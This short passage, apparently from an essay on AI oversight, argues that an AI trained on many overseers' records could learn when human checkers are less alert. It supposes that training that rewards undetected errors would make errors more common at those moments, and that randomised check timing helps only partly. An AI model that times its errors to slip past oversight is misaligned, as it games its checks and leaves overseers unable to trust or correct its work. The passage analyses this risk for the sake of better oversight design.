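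Finally, a subject's opponent learns from one partner or one roomful of people, while a developer can train an AI system on records from thousands of overseers. A large sample helped a neural network predict play in O'Neill's card game, and a popular coding agent would have far more data. If people are less alert once a task or two has passed since a visible failure, training that rewards undetected errors could make errors more common at those moments. A computer that picked the checks at random would remove any pattern in their timing, but the person checking would still have to notice the error.
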